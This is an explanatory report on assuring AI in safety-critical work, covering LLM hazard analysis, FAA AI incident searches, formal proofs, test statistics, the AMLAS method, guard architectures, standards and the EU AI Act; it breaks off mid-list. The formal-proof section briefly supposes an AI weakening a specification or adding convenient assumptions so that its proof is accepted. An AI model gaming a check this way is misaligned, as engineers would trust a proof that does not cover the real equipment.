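Hong and colleagues had language models work through their checklist for a system that itself contains language models. One command in the analysis was a data scientist's decision to modify the system's models. They found language models effective at exploring different problems systematically, and they leave practitioners to review the results and decide what to change. Their judgement comes from a worked example, which supports using a model to prompt a team's thinking, but a company that wanted to replace the team would need to know how many hazards the model misses.

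Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found that five models consistently gave no precautionary warning when several sensors were high at once but each was still below its own limit. The test used 1,800 queries across 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. Scores on the scenarios where the models gave no warning ranged from 0 to 0.208 on one measure and from 0 to 0.592 on another. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, the models were almost perfect, scoring from 0.975 to 1. Putting the readings in a table instead of prose did not consistently help.

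This matters for hazard studies because a HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time, so a team might hope a model would notice dangerous combinations. But Iqbal tested models on sensor readings, not on a whole hazard study, and they included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The result also depends on which scenarios call for a warning. Three high readings may mean a reactor is running out of control, or only that a pump is working at full load.

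A better experiment would give a model and a team of experts the same drawings and compare the hazards each lists. Suppose the experts find 40 real hazards. The model lists 60, of which 30 match the experts' list, 10 are real hazards the experts missed, and 20 could not happen, such as one involving a pump the plant does not have. The 20 impossible hazards are a nuisance, but at three minutes each, engineers can reject them in an hour.

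Comparing the two lists also gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. The model found 30 of the experts' 40 hazards, or three-quarters. If it found the same share of all hazards, the 40 real ones on its list imply a total of about 53. The two lists together contain 50, so about three remain undiscovered.

The estimate of three missing hazards assumes that the model and the experts overlook different things. But a language model learns from what people have written, including textbooks and accident reports by experts like these, so it will tend to overlook the same hazards. If it does, the true number is higher than three.

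Mistakes in a list are much easier to catch than omissions, because readers can check what is listed but have nowhere to look up the hazards that an analysis left out. For example, *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, credits a journal article about automating HAZOP to Qi and colleagues, while *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) credits an article with the same title in the same journal to Lee and colleagues. At least one of these references is almost certainly wrong, and anyone can find out which by checking the journal.

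The software around the model can also cause omissions. For example, if it cuts off long answers, the last hazards on the list disappear and the team may never know. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* argues that such tools can exert the kind of unsafe control that STPA was designed to find, and that nobody examines them for it.

Engineers who write their own list before reading the model's are more likely to notice a gap than those who start by correcting the model's, and they stay in practice. In March 2026, HSE commissioned a survey of how engineers in infrastructure and process industries use AI to make decisions and solve problems in safety-related work.

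### Close encounters near Washington

Incident records reveal dangers that have already almost caused an accident. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), on the January 2025 collision near Washington, includes counts of how often commercial aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024:

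| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

Most of the 15,214 events were not near collisions. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and the counts do not show which events involved this. The number of events therefore depends heavily on the chosen distance. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that early and later estimates conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and publish a database of such encounters.

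The FAA already had software that searched for dangerous encounters. Its Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system scans radar data for aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other. It calculates an index from their current distance, projected closest distance and closing speed, with lower numbers meaning more risk, and sends the riskiest encounters to reviewers.

The system sent 874 reports from the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that their reviews were subjective and concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without the software. They had identified a hot spot where the aircraft later collided and proposed changes to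 the helicopter routes, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted.

A more advanced search could still have missed the airport by using the wrong measure. TCAS issued 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights there, below the national average of 21.7, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257. But the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, too low for TCAS to issue these advisories, so a ranking based on them would have left out the most dangerous encounters.

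### Sorting written reports

Pilots and controllers also describe incidents in their own words. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace between March 2013 and March 2024, of which 90 described close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes. A keyword search for "helicopter" would miss a report that mentions only a "Black Hawk". A language model can identify that report as involving a helicopter, and can assign each report to categories such as "close call" or "radio problem".

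Even a good classifier selects mostly irrelevant reports when relevant ones are so rare. One that recognised 95 percent of the close calls and wrongly selected 1 percent of the other reports would select about 86 close calls and 1,724 others. Staff would still have to read only about 1,800 reports instead of 172,518.

Finding the four or five close calls the classifier missed is harder. If staff read 1,000 of the rejected reports at random, they would have about a 3 percent chance of finding any. A better test would be to mix in old reports that staff already know to be relevant and count how many the classifier selects.

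The FAA used an AI model to categorise the reports for the investigation. The resulting summary covered evasive action by pilots, complex airspace, poor communication, abandoned landings and approaches to runway 33, where the airliner was about to land. The NTSB also individually read 13 reports from a separate NASA system. Its list included two problems missing from the AI-based summary: helicopters flying too high, and one controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. Both problems were present on the night of the accident. The comparison is not a fair test of the model, because the reports were different and the NTSB's staff already knew how the accident had happened.

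### The FAA's search for hot spots

Two months after the collision, the FAA said it had begun using AI to search its flight data. Homendy told reporters that "the next big accident is in the data right now", but was not confident that AI was the solution, according to Roll Call's *FAA data should've been red flag before crash, senators say* (2025).

The FAA has since changed its rules after such searches. *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, by the agency's head, Bedford, describes a nationwide analysis with "AI-enabled tools" of airports where helicopters cross the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. The analysis showed that controllers relied on pilots to keep apart by sight in places where this was not safe enough. In March 2026 the FAA suspended this practice between helicopters and aeroplanes in busy controlled airspace, where controllers must now use radar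 to keep them apart.

*Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (Pawlyk, June 2026) reported that the FAA was using Foundry, a tool from the software company Palantir, to predict problems with take-offs and landings. Foundry combines radar data, accident records, weather data and drone sightings, according to the trade site FODNews. Human analysts review the locations it flags and decide what to do.

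In April 2026, the FAA banned side-by-side landings on parallel runways in San Francisco after Foundry flagged a cluster of TCAS alerts linked to wrongly applied landing procedures. TCAS often gives alerts on parallel approaches when nothing is wrong, so analysts had to establish that this cluster reflected a real problem. *SFO Delays Quadruple Following FAA Decision to Halt Simultaneous Parallel Landings* (Smits, 2026) reports that average delays rose from about 5 minutes to 20 after the ban.

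It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from machine learning. Counting alerts at each runway does not require it, and an FAA official quoted in The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026) said the data had always existed but in separate systems. Joining the databases may have been the most important step.

The Independent reports that Foundry could not have prevented the March 2026 collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport because the tool searches for recurring patterns. An aeroplane hit a fire truck there, and both pilots died. The airport's fire trucks had no transponders, and the ground radar gave no alert. According to FODNews, the FAA now uses Foundry to find other airports with the same gap. Homendy called a demonstration "pretty impressive", but FODNews reports that she thinks the results depend on how analysts set the tool's parameters.

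The FAA could test Foundry by running it on data up to the end of 2024 and checking whether the helicopter route in Washington ranks near the top. This would probably make the tool look better than it is, because its developers now know what to look for. The FAA could instead record today's ranking and see where serious incidents occur. But if it fixes the problems at the highest-ranked airports, incidents there should fall, and a good ranking would look wrong. To account for this, the FAA would have to compare airports where it had acted with similar ones where it had not yet done so.

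### Proofs that software meets its specification

For some software, engineers can prove that a particular failure will not happen. Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. Once a second, it closes the valve if the tank holds 95 litres or more and opens it otherwise. At most 2 litres flow in per second. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres, and the proof has three steps:

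1. At the start, the tank holds no more than 100 litres.
2. If it holds less than 95 litres, the valve is open, and a second later the tank holds less than 97.
3. If it holds between 95 and 100 litres, the valve is closed and the level does not rise.

So if the level is within the limit at one second, it is also within the limit at the next, and at every second after that. The proof covers every possible sequence of levels, not only those that someone has tested.

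Engineers can write a program, its specification and a proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Its core is small enough for experts to examine closely, and it applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A language model can submit many bad proofs without doing any harm, because the checker rejects them.

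Railways used software proofs long before AI could write them. Driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro have run since 1998 with safety software that engineers developed with formal proof. Such proofs can take a lot of work. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification, which took about 200,000 lines of proof and some 20 person-years.

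AI could greatly reduce that cost. In 2026, AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of theorems that people had not managed to prove. But a theorem usually has a short, settled statement, while the specification for control software has to describe valves, sensors and operators, and nobody has settled it in advance.

In the tank example, the proof assumes that the valve closes at once. If a real valve lets water in at the full rate for another two seconds, the level could rise from almost 97 litres to almost 101, and the tank would overflow. The checker would still accept the proof, because the proof is correct for a valve that closes at once.

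An AI that has to produce an acceptable proof might also weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption, for example that the level never reaches 95 litres. If two assumptions contradict each other, it can prove anything. Engineers therefore have to set the specification themselves and read every assumption in the finished proof.

A proof about software also does not reduce hardware failures. The valves are the weakest part of the pressure protection system, and perfect software would not make them more reliable.

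Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million, aiming to use proofs to control AI in settings such as power grids. Under the original plan, experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour. An AI would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller met the specification in that model, and a checker would accept or reject the proof. Operators could then use a controller that nobody fully understood, provided the model described the real grid accurately enough.

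### What a check can cover

When people can check an AI's output independently, they don't have to trust the AI. They have to trust the check and whatever it takes for granted:

| Output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about control software | Run a proof checker | Whether the specification and assumptions fit the real equipment |
| A close encounter between aircraft | Replay the radar tracks | Encounters that the search missed |
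| A report classified as a close call | Read the report | Close calls in rejected reports |
| A hazard on a list | Trace its causes and consequences on the drawings | Hazards that nobody listed |

Of these outputs, only the proof can be shown by checking to be complete, and only for the property in the specification. EASA's idea that fully checked tools may not need their own qualification therefore suits an AI that writes proofs much better than one that lists hazards. Engineers could confirm all 50 hazards on a list without discovering that the AI had missed another. The missed hazard would probably be absent from the specification too, so an AI could prove that the software met all its requirements while the plant remained dangerous.

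Engineers can estimate how often a model misses hazards by giving it the original drawings of plants that later had accidents and checking whether it finds the causes. Unpublished accidents make a better test, because the model may have learned the causes of published ones during training. The estimate applies only to plants and hazards similar to those in the test, and a new process may fail in ways that no earlier plant has.

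## Showing that a learned safety function can be relied on

Engineers who want a learned component to guard against a hazard have to show how rarely the component will fail. They can start with testing, and a few hundred tests are enough to support a modest claim. But those tests have to meet conditions that are hard to satisfy when the component relies on a camera.

### Three divided by the number of tests

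If a function fails each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A camera that misses at least one hand in 100 would therefore pass 300 tests without a miss at most one time in 20.

The general rule comes from setting the chance of passing to 5 percent and solving for p:

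**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

After n demands without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand, p, is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

The table applies the rule to the weakest performance that each safety integrity level allows. For functions with frequent demands, the levels limit failures per hour rather than per demand, so the rule gives a number of hours.

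| Level | Rare demands: tests without a failure | Frequent demands: hours without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |

How often a hand comes near the blade determines which column applies. If workers open the machine only at an annual overhaul, 300 tests are enough for the SIL 2 figure. If a hand comes near the blade once an hour, SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the camera may miss only one hand in a million. Showing that would take 3 million tests without a miss.

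A safety integrity level under IEC 61508 requires more than passing the tests. The level's limit on failures covers the whole chain, including the brake, and the standard also requires design and checking work to deal with systematic failures.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a demand. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

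Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20 percent of its true value requires observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to support a claim about the injury rate.

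Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million. But up to three of its crashes were fatal, and with three failures the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 7.8/n, or 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo. That limit is above the human rate, so the count alone cannot rule out that Waymo's cars have more fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo also drove most of these miles carrying paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before releasing the cars.

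### What invalidates the count

The rule works only if each test is an independent sample of the demands that the function will face in use. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), testers have to choose demands at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, rather than just using it for a while. They also have to reproduce the real environment and judge each result correctly.

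Camera tests easily break these conditions. For example, 300 consecutive images of one worker walking past count as one demand, not 300. Testers cannot send real people in front of a moving truck 300 times, so they use dummies, which may be easier or harder to recognise. If they run every test during the day shift, they learn nothing about the night shift. If a tenth of demands come at night and the camera misses one person in five then, it misses at least 2 percent overall, even though its perfect score in the daytime tests would seem to support SIL 2.

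Developers can also invalidate the count by choosing among models after seeing the results. If they train 20 models that each miss one person in 100 and run each on its own set of 300 tests, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck.

Developers can still support the claim after a miss during the tests by running more tests. For SIL 2, one miss raises the requirement from 300 tests to about 470, so Bloomfield and Rushby seem too pessimistic when they call the number needed after a failure "astronomical". The harder problem is that the developers will want to correct the cause, and retraining resets the count to zero. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement also undermines earlier checks, because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour that testers examined. A company can avoid this by freezing each version and testing it before release.

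Distribution shift can break the rule without any change to the model. Suppose the camera misses fewer than 1 percent of people, and then the warehouse opens a cold store where workers wear hooded coats. If 5 percent of demands involve people in these coats and the camera misses 40 percent of those people, the coats alone add 2 percentage points to the miss rate. The old tests still correctly describe the warehouse before the cold store opened.

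### A safety argument in six stages

A test count depends on many assumptions, so an assessor also needs to see where the requirements, the images and the model came from. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, divides this work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the safety case. The example of the warehouse truck, which has a human driver and an AI camera that can stop it, shows how the stages fit together. The figures in the example are invented.

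**Scoping** defines what the learned component must contribute to the safety of the whole truck. The truck travels at up to 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop, including a half-second delay. The owner decides that the truck must stop in time for at least 99 of every 100 people the driver overlooks. The team also records that the setting is a lit indoor warehouse with dry floors, so that anyone who later wants to use the camera in a misty cold store can see that the argument does not cover it.

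**Requirements for the model** restate that goal in terms the developers can measure in images. The camera takes 10 images a second and the truck needs 2 metres to stop, so if detection starts at 4 metres, the model has 10 images in which to detect the person before the truck must brake. The team might require it to detect the person in three consecutive images of the ten, whether the person is standing, walking or kneeling, and at any light level in the warehouse.

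A simpler requirement, such as detecting people in 95 percent of images, would not be enough, because a model could meet it while missing every image of one person in 20, and the truck would hit those people. If the model instead missed one in 20 images of each person, it would still meet the requirement, but the truck would nearly always stop.

**Data management** concerns whether the images suit the requirement. They have to be relevant to the warehouse, cover all the required conditions, have accurate labels and include enough of the rare cases. If kneeling workers appear in 1 percent of the footage but make up a quarter of the people drivers overlook, the team has to collect more images of them. It then divides the data into three sets, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one that the developers do not see.

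**Model learning** is the training itself. The developers record which models they tried, why they chose the one they used, and how they set the threshold, including how many false stops they accepted. An assessor can then check, for example, whether they set the threshold for safety or to reduce complaints.

**Verification** uses the third set of data and is preferably done by people who did not train the model. They might find that the model detects the person in all 300 approaches, which supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent. But if the 300 approaches are split equally among ten conditions, only 30 involve kneeling workers, which supports only a miss rate below 10 percent for that condition. The team would need 300 kneeling approaches to support the 1 percent claim for kneeling workers.

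Simulation can supply more approaches. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) recommends simulation for carefully chosen stress tests, and physical tests to confirm the simulation and find effects it leaves out, such as hardware delays. Even a thousand simulated kneeling workers are useful only if the model makes the same mistakes with them as with real workers.

In **deployment**, the team installs the model on the truck. The truck's computer might process only seven images a second instead of ten, or vibration might blur the images. The team therefore repeats some tests with the real camera, computer and brakes, and decides how to record errors once the truck is in use.

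Teams often have to return to earlier stages. If verification reveals a weakness with kneeling workers, they go back to the data and retrain, and the verification set that revealed the problem is no longer unseen. AMLAS makes gaps in the argument easier to find, but it does not specify how many images or tests are enough. Two teams could complete all six stages and end up with very different miss rates.

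### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that the model's errors matter less. Egawa and Mariani summarise three architectures for this from ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps actions within safe limits, and redundant models. They reserve redundant models for cases where neither a backup nor known limits are available.

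#### A conventional backup

A backup takes over when a detection mechanism finds that the learned component may be unreliable. The backup can be a simple, safe action. On the truck, ordinary code could slow the vehicle to a crawl if the image is too dark or blurred, or if the camera stops sending images.

The backup doesn't help if nothing looks wrong. A kneeling worker in a sharp, well-lit image may score as low as a sack of flour, and the detection mechanism then won't switch to the backup. Making the mechanism more sensitive would catch some of these cases, but the truck would then drive very slowly for much of the day.

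#### A supervisor with safe limits

A supervisor checks each action against fixed limits and overrides it if necessary. For the truck, it could compare the speed with the distance to the nearest object, as measured by a laser scanner. If v is the speed in metres per second, the truck covers 0.5v metres during the half-second delay and another v²/4 while braking at 2 metres per second every second. The supervisor therefore allows a speed only if 0.5v + v²/4 is no more than the measured distance:

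| Distance to nearest object | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 3.75 m | 3 m/s |

If the camera misses a person, the truck still slows down, because the scanner reacts to any object. But a truck has to touch a pallet to pick it up, so the owner must let it creep forward at the pick-up points. There, only the camera and the driver protect someone standing between the forks and a pallet. The scanner may also miss a person leaning out from a shelf above its beam.

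The same supervisor can limit an AI controller, because the formula does not depend on whether a person or learned software chose the speed. The owner can therefore reuse the code and most of the evidence when AI takes over the driving. The supervisor then protects people from the AI's actions instead of from a danger the AI failed to detect. The owner still has to check whether AI driving creates new kinds of danger. For example, learned software might turn the truck sharply while someone is standing beside it and hit them with its rear end, which a limit on forward speed would not prevent.

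Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that AI controls within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can tell whether the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Neither system has to recognise objects. A self-driving car is much harder to supervise because its safe limits depend on where people and other vehicles are. If the supervisor gets this information from the same learned perception as the controller, neither will respond to a pedestrian that the perception fails to detect.

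A supervisor can also intervene too often. Nuclear plants reduce this problem with a limitation system that corrects the plant's behaviour before the emergency shutdown has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar role for AI. If a learned component slowed the truck early and smoothly in 90 of every 100 dangerous situations, the supervisor would have to brake hard in only 10. When the learned component missed a danger, the result would usually be a jolt instead of an injury, so the developers would not need strong evidence about that component.

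#### Redundant, diverse models

Redundant learned models examine the same scene, and a voting rule combines their answers. Three independent models that each miss one person in 100 would all miss only one person in a million. But if any one of them could stop the truck, there would be up to three times as many false stops as with one model. Requiring two votes would reduce false stops but raise the misses to about three people in 10,000.

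Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit, as with the two cameras above the blade. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or types of AI. Even so, all three models may miss a person who is almost entirely behind a pallet.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse models usually do better than a single model, but see no practical way to prove that they fail independently. They doubt, for example, that any test set would have included an accident like the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

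Combining sensors can even introduce an error. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software switched priority between sensors and classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. As a result, it never predicted her path correctly.

### Can testing replace an understanding of the design?

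Regulators accept aircraft software with failure rates too low to test directly. An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about even. A billion hours of testing would take one aircraft about 115,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft more than a century.

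Engineers avoid this by examining how the software works. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a thorough examination makes them 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting another 10n hours without one. The first few aircraft might need evidence for only 100,000 hours in their first year, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough, and each year of operation without a failure would provide evidence for the next.

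An example with cameras shows why earlier knowledge matters so much. Assume that good models miss one hand in 1,000 and bad ones miss one in 100, and that an assessor gives each model the same 300 tests:

| Before the tests | Models that pass | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good models, 90 bad | about 12 | 37 percent |
| 95 good models, 5 bad | about 71 | 0.3 percent |

The assessor sees the same perfect score in both cases, but in the second it is convincing because most of the models were good to begin with.

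Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can have this earlier confidence in most learned components, because examining a model's internal numbers doesn't reveal whether it will work in every case. They therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with conventional guards. They compare eight architectures, and the four they consider strongly assurable all include a conventional backup. Mathematical proofs about small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, provide some of the missing understanding, but not yet for cameras that recognise people.

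*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for statistical evidence. It proposes treating an AI system as a mathematical model with random errors and giving it part of the budget for random hardware failures. For example, if SIL 2 allows a total failure probability of 0.01 and the sensors and brakes account for 0.002, the learned component may have a failure probability of up to 0.008. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take about 375 tests without a failure.

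The disagreement is partly about what "random" means. Missing a dark glove is a systematic failure, but nobody knows whether the next hand will be in one. If dark gloves appear at a steady rate, the plant can estimate the probability of a miss from a random sample, just as it can estimate the probability that a worn switch will fail. If the plant starts issuing dark gloves to everyone, the estimate no longer holds. The failure rate of switches rarely changes so suddenly.

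For a function that faces few demands and needs only SIL 1 or SIL 2, the statistical approach seems workable, provided the owner controls the setting and samples demands at random. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that operational experience and statistical testing, with some analysis of the assumptions, can support a modest claim. Their objection is decisive for claims such as one failure in a billion hours, which neither more tests nor better sampling could support.

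### Monitoring after release

Supporters of statistical evidence can also keep collecting it while the truck is in use. The truck's owner can use smaller failures as evidence, since they happen more often than injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold in use. If one claim is that the vehicle keeps at least a metre from pedestrians, the owner can count how often it comes closer.

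In an invented example, a fleet of trucks comes within a metre of someone 50 times a month. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about seven, so a month with 80 close passes would be a clear warning. If the fleet had one collision every two years and that rate doubled, the owner might need several years to notice.

The pattern can also help identify the cause. If close passes increase for one truck, its lens may be dirty. An increase across the fleet suggests a problem with the model, the warehouse or the safety case.

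However, the camera's own records cannot show how many dangers it missed, because they include only the people it detected. If it stopped detecting people altogether, its records for the month would show no missed dangers. The owner therefore needs another source of data, such as the laser scanner or staff who review randomly chosen footage.

Monitoring can also make a fleet safer over time. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps running and some repairs fail. This improvement depends on companies reporting and investigating failures promptly, as airlines do. Repairing a learned component means retraining it, so the company has to test each repaired version again.

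The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users of a system face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable at the start and experience then lowers the estimate further. If the developers have run only a modest number of tests before release, they need another basis for judging the initial risk tolerable, such as a conventional guard, a low speed or a small number of trucks.

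### How much to prove

The amount of evidence depends mainly on what the plant expects the AI to do:

| | Extra protection, no safety credit | Safety function at SIL 1 or 2 | AI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner has to show | It cannot weaken the protection that earns credit | It responds to enough demands in the stated setting | Its errors leave a tolerable risk after the guards have acted |
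| Main evidence | Separation, and harmless false interventions | A staged safety argument and representative tests | Evidence for the guards, and how often the AI needs them |
| After retraining | Check that the separation still holds | Repeat the tests | Measure the demands on the guards again |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of AI used without safety credit. An AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the prediction, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. The two systems can use the same sensors, but the owner then has to show that the AI cannot block or change the signals to the shutdown system, for example because it reads them through a one-way connection.

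The paper puts the AI at ISO/IEC's level D, which assumes that it cannot affect the safety function. Level C seems more accurate, because operators who see a leak spreading may act before the shutdown has to, which changes how often the shutdown is needed. Operators might also wait too long if the prediction looks harmless. Separating the wiring doesn't prevent that, so the owner should test how operators respond to wrong predictions.

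According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above because it can make software harder to understand, predict and verify. Standards for trains, process plants and machinery are equally strict. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* interprets the rule more narrowly, as applying to AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. Under that interpretation, the rule would not apply to a camera that detects people.

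Even on the narrow reading, the standard gives developers little help, because its tables of measures for each level suit software that people write from a specification. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that a function for complex situations may meet its specification and still be unsafe in a case nobody foresaw. It suggests adding tables of measures for particular kinds of AI, with stricter measures at higher levels. These would make assessments more consistent, but someone would first have to find out how much each measure reduces missed dangers.

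Experts also disagree about how much to require below SIL 1. Kindermann, who works on the new AI specification, reports that some people want only light rules there. He sees a case for asking AI developers to manage their requirements and versions and to prove that their concept is valid, because some developers are satisfied once a system has behaved well on some data. This would add work for a function credited with little or no risk reduction, but plant staff cannot investigate a model's errors without knowing which version is running.

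A good guard can greatly reduce the evidence needed for an AI controller. Suppose a driverless truck encounters 100 people a day and heads for one in every 1,000. Without a guard, it would hit about 36 people a year. With an independent scanner that fails once in 1,000 demands, it would hit one about every 27 years. To match that without the scanner, the driving software could head for no more than one person in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that rate would take 3 million encounters without an error, or 82 years for one truck, while showing a rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters, or a month. The owner also has to prove that the scanner works, which engineers know how to do.

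### New standards for cars and industry

Carmakers have had guidance specifically for AI since December 2024, when ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to AI in safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and focuses on machine learning. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults, so a missed pedestrian counts as a safety problem even if nothing has broken. Its subjects include safety requirements, data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. It does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks, or give specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

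ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 registered projects for two full standards, ISO 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and ISO 8800-2 on general requirements. Work on a companion report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive uses began in June 2026.

Industry is further behind. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to build on TR 5469, which describes methods but sets no requirements. The project for Part 1 began in May 2024. DIN, the German standards body, says this part will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI, because people in both fields have to agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

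The consultancy Reynolds & Moore expects TS 22440 to be the first international standard specifically for the functional safety of AI in industry. The text was still a draft when the consultancy held a webinar on the series on 30 June 2026. A company that designs an AI safety function to that draft may have to redo part of its safety case if the final version differs.

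## How the law treats AI used for safety

The law can require an outside check before a company sells a safety function that uses machine learning. The European Union sorts AI systems into classes and sets duties for each class. Britain's Health and Safety Executive instead enforces a general duty to reduce risk at work, whatever the technology.

### The AI Act's "safety component"

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether AI in a product falls into this class depends largely on whether it is a safety component. EU lawmakers changed the definition of that term in July 2026 in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

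- It "fulfils a safety function", meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property.

A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand meets the first condition, which describes AI for safety. Learned software that starts the press's next stroke does not protect anyone, but it meets the second condition, which concerns the safety of AI, because a wrong start could crush a hand. The definition covers both systems, but neither condition requires the maker to show that the camera makes the press safer than it was before.

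The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". The provider, usually the AI's developer, determines the AI's intended purpose. AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. But the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software might speed up a press by predicting when the operator has finished loading it. That software is still a safety component because a wrong prediction could injure the operator.

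### Two routes to high risk

Under the product route, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. For example, a camera that uses AI to keep lift doors from closing on people is high-risk, because lifts need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. If a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed, and a product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

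The second route classes AI as high-risk if its use is on a list, which includes safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned system that closes a gas main when it detects dangerous pressure would be high-risk. Railways and chemical plants are not on the list. Providers of infrastructure AI assess it themselves, without a notified body. They can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but they have to document their reasons and register the system.

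Providers of high-risk AI have to:

- manage its risks throughout its life;
- use training and test data of suitable quality;
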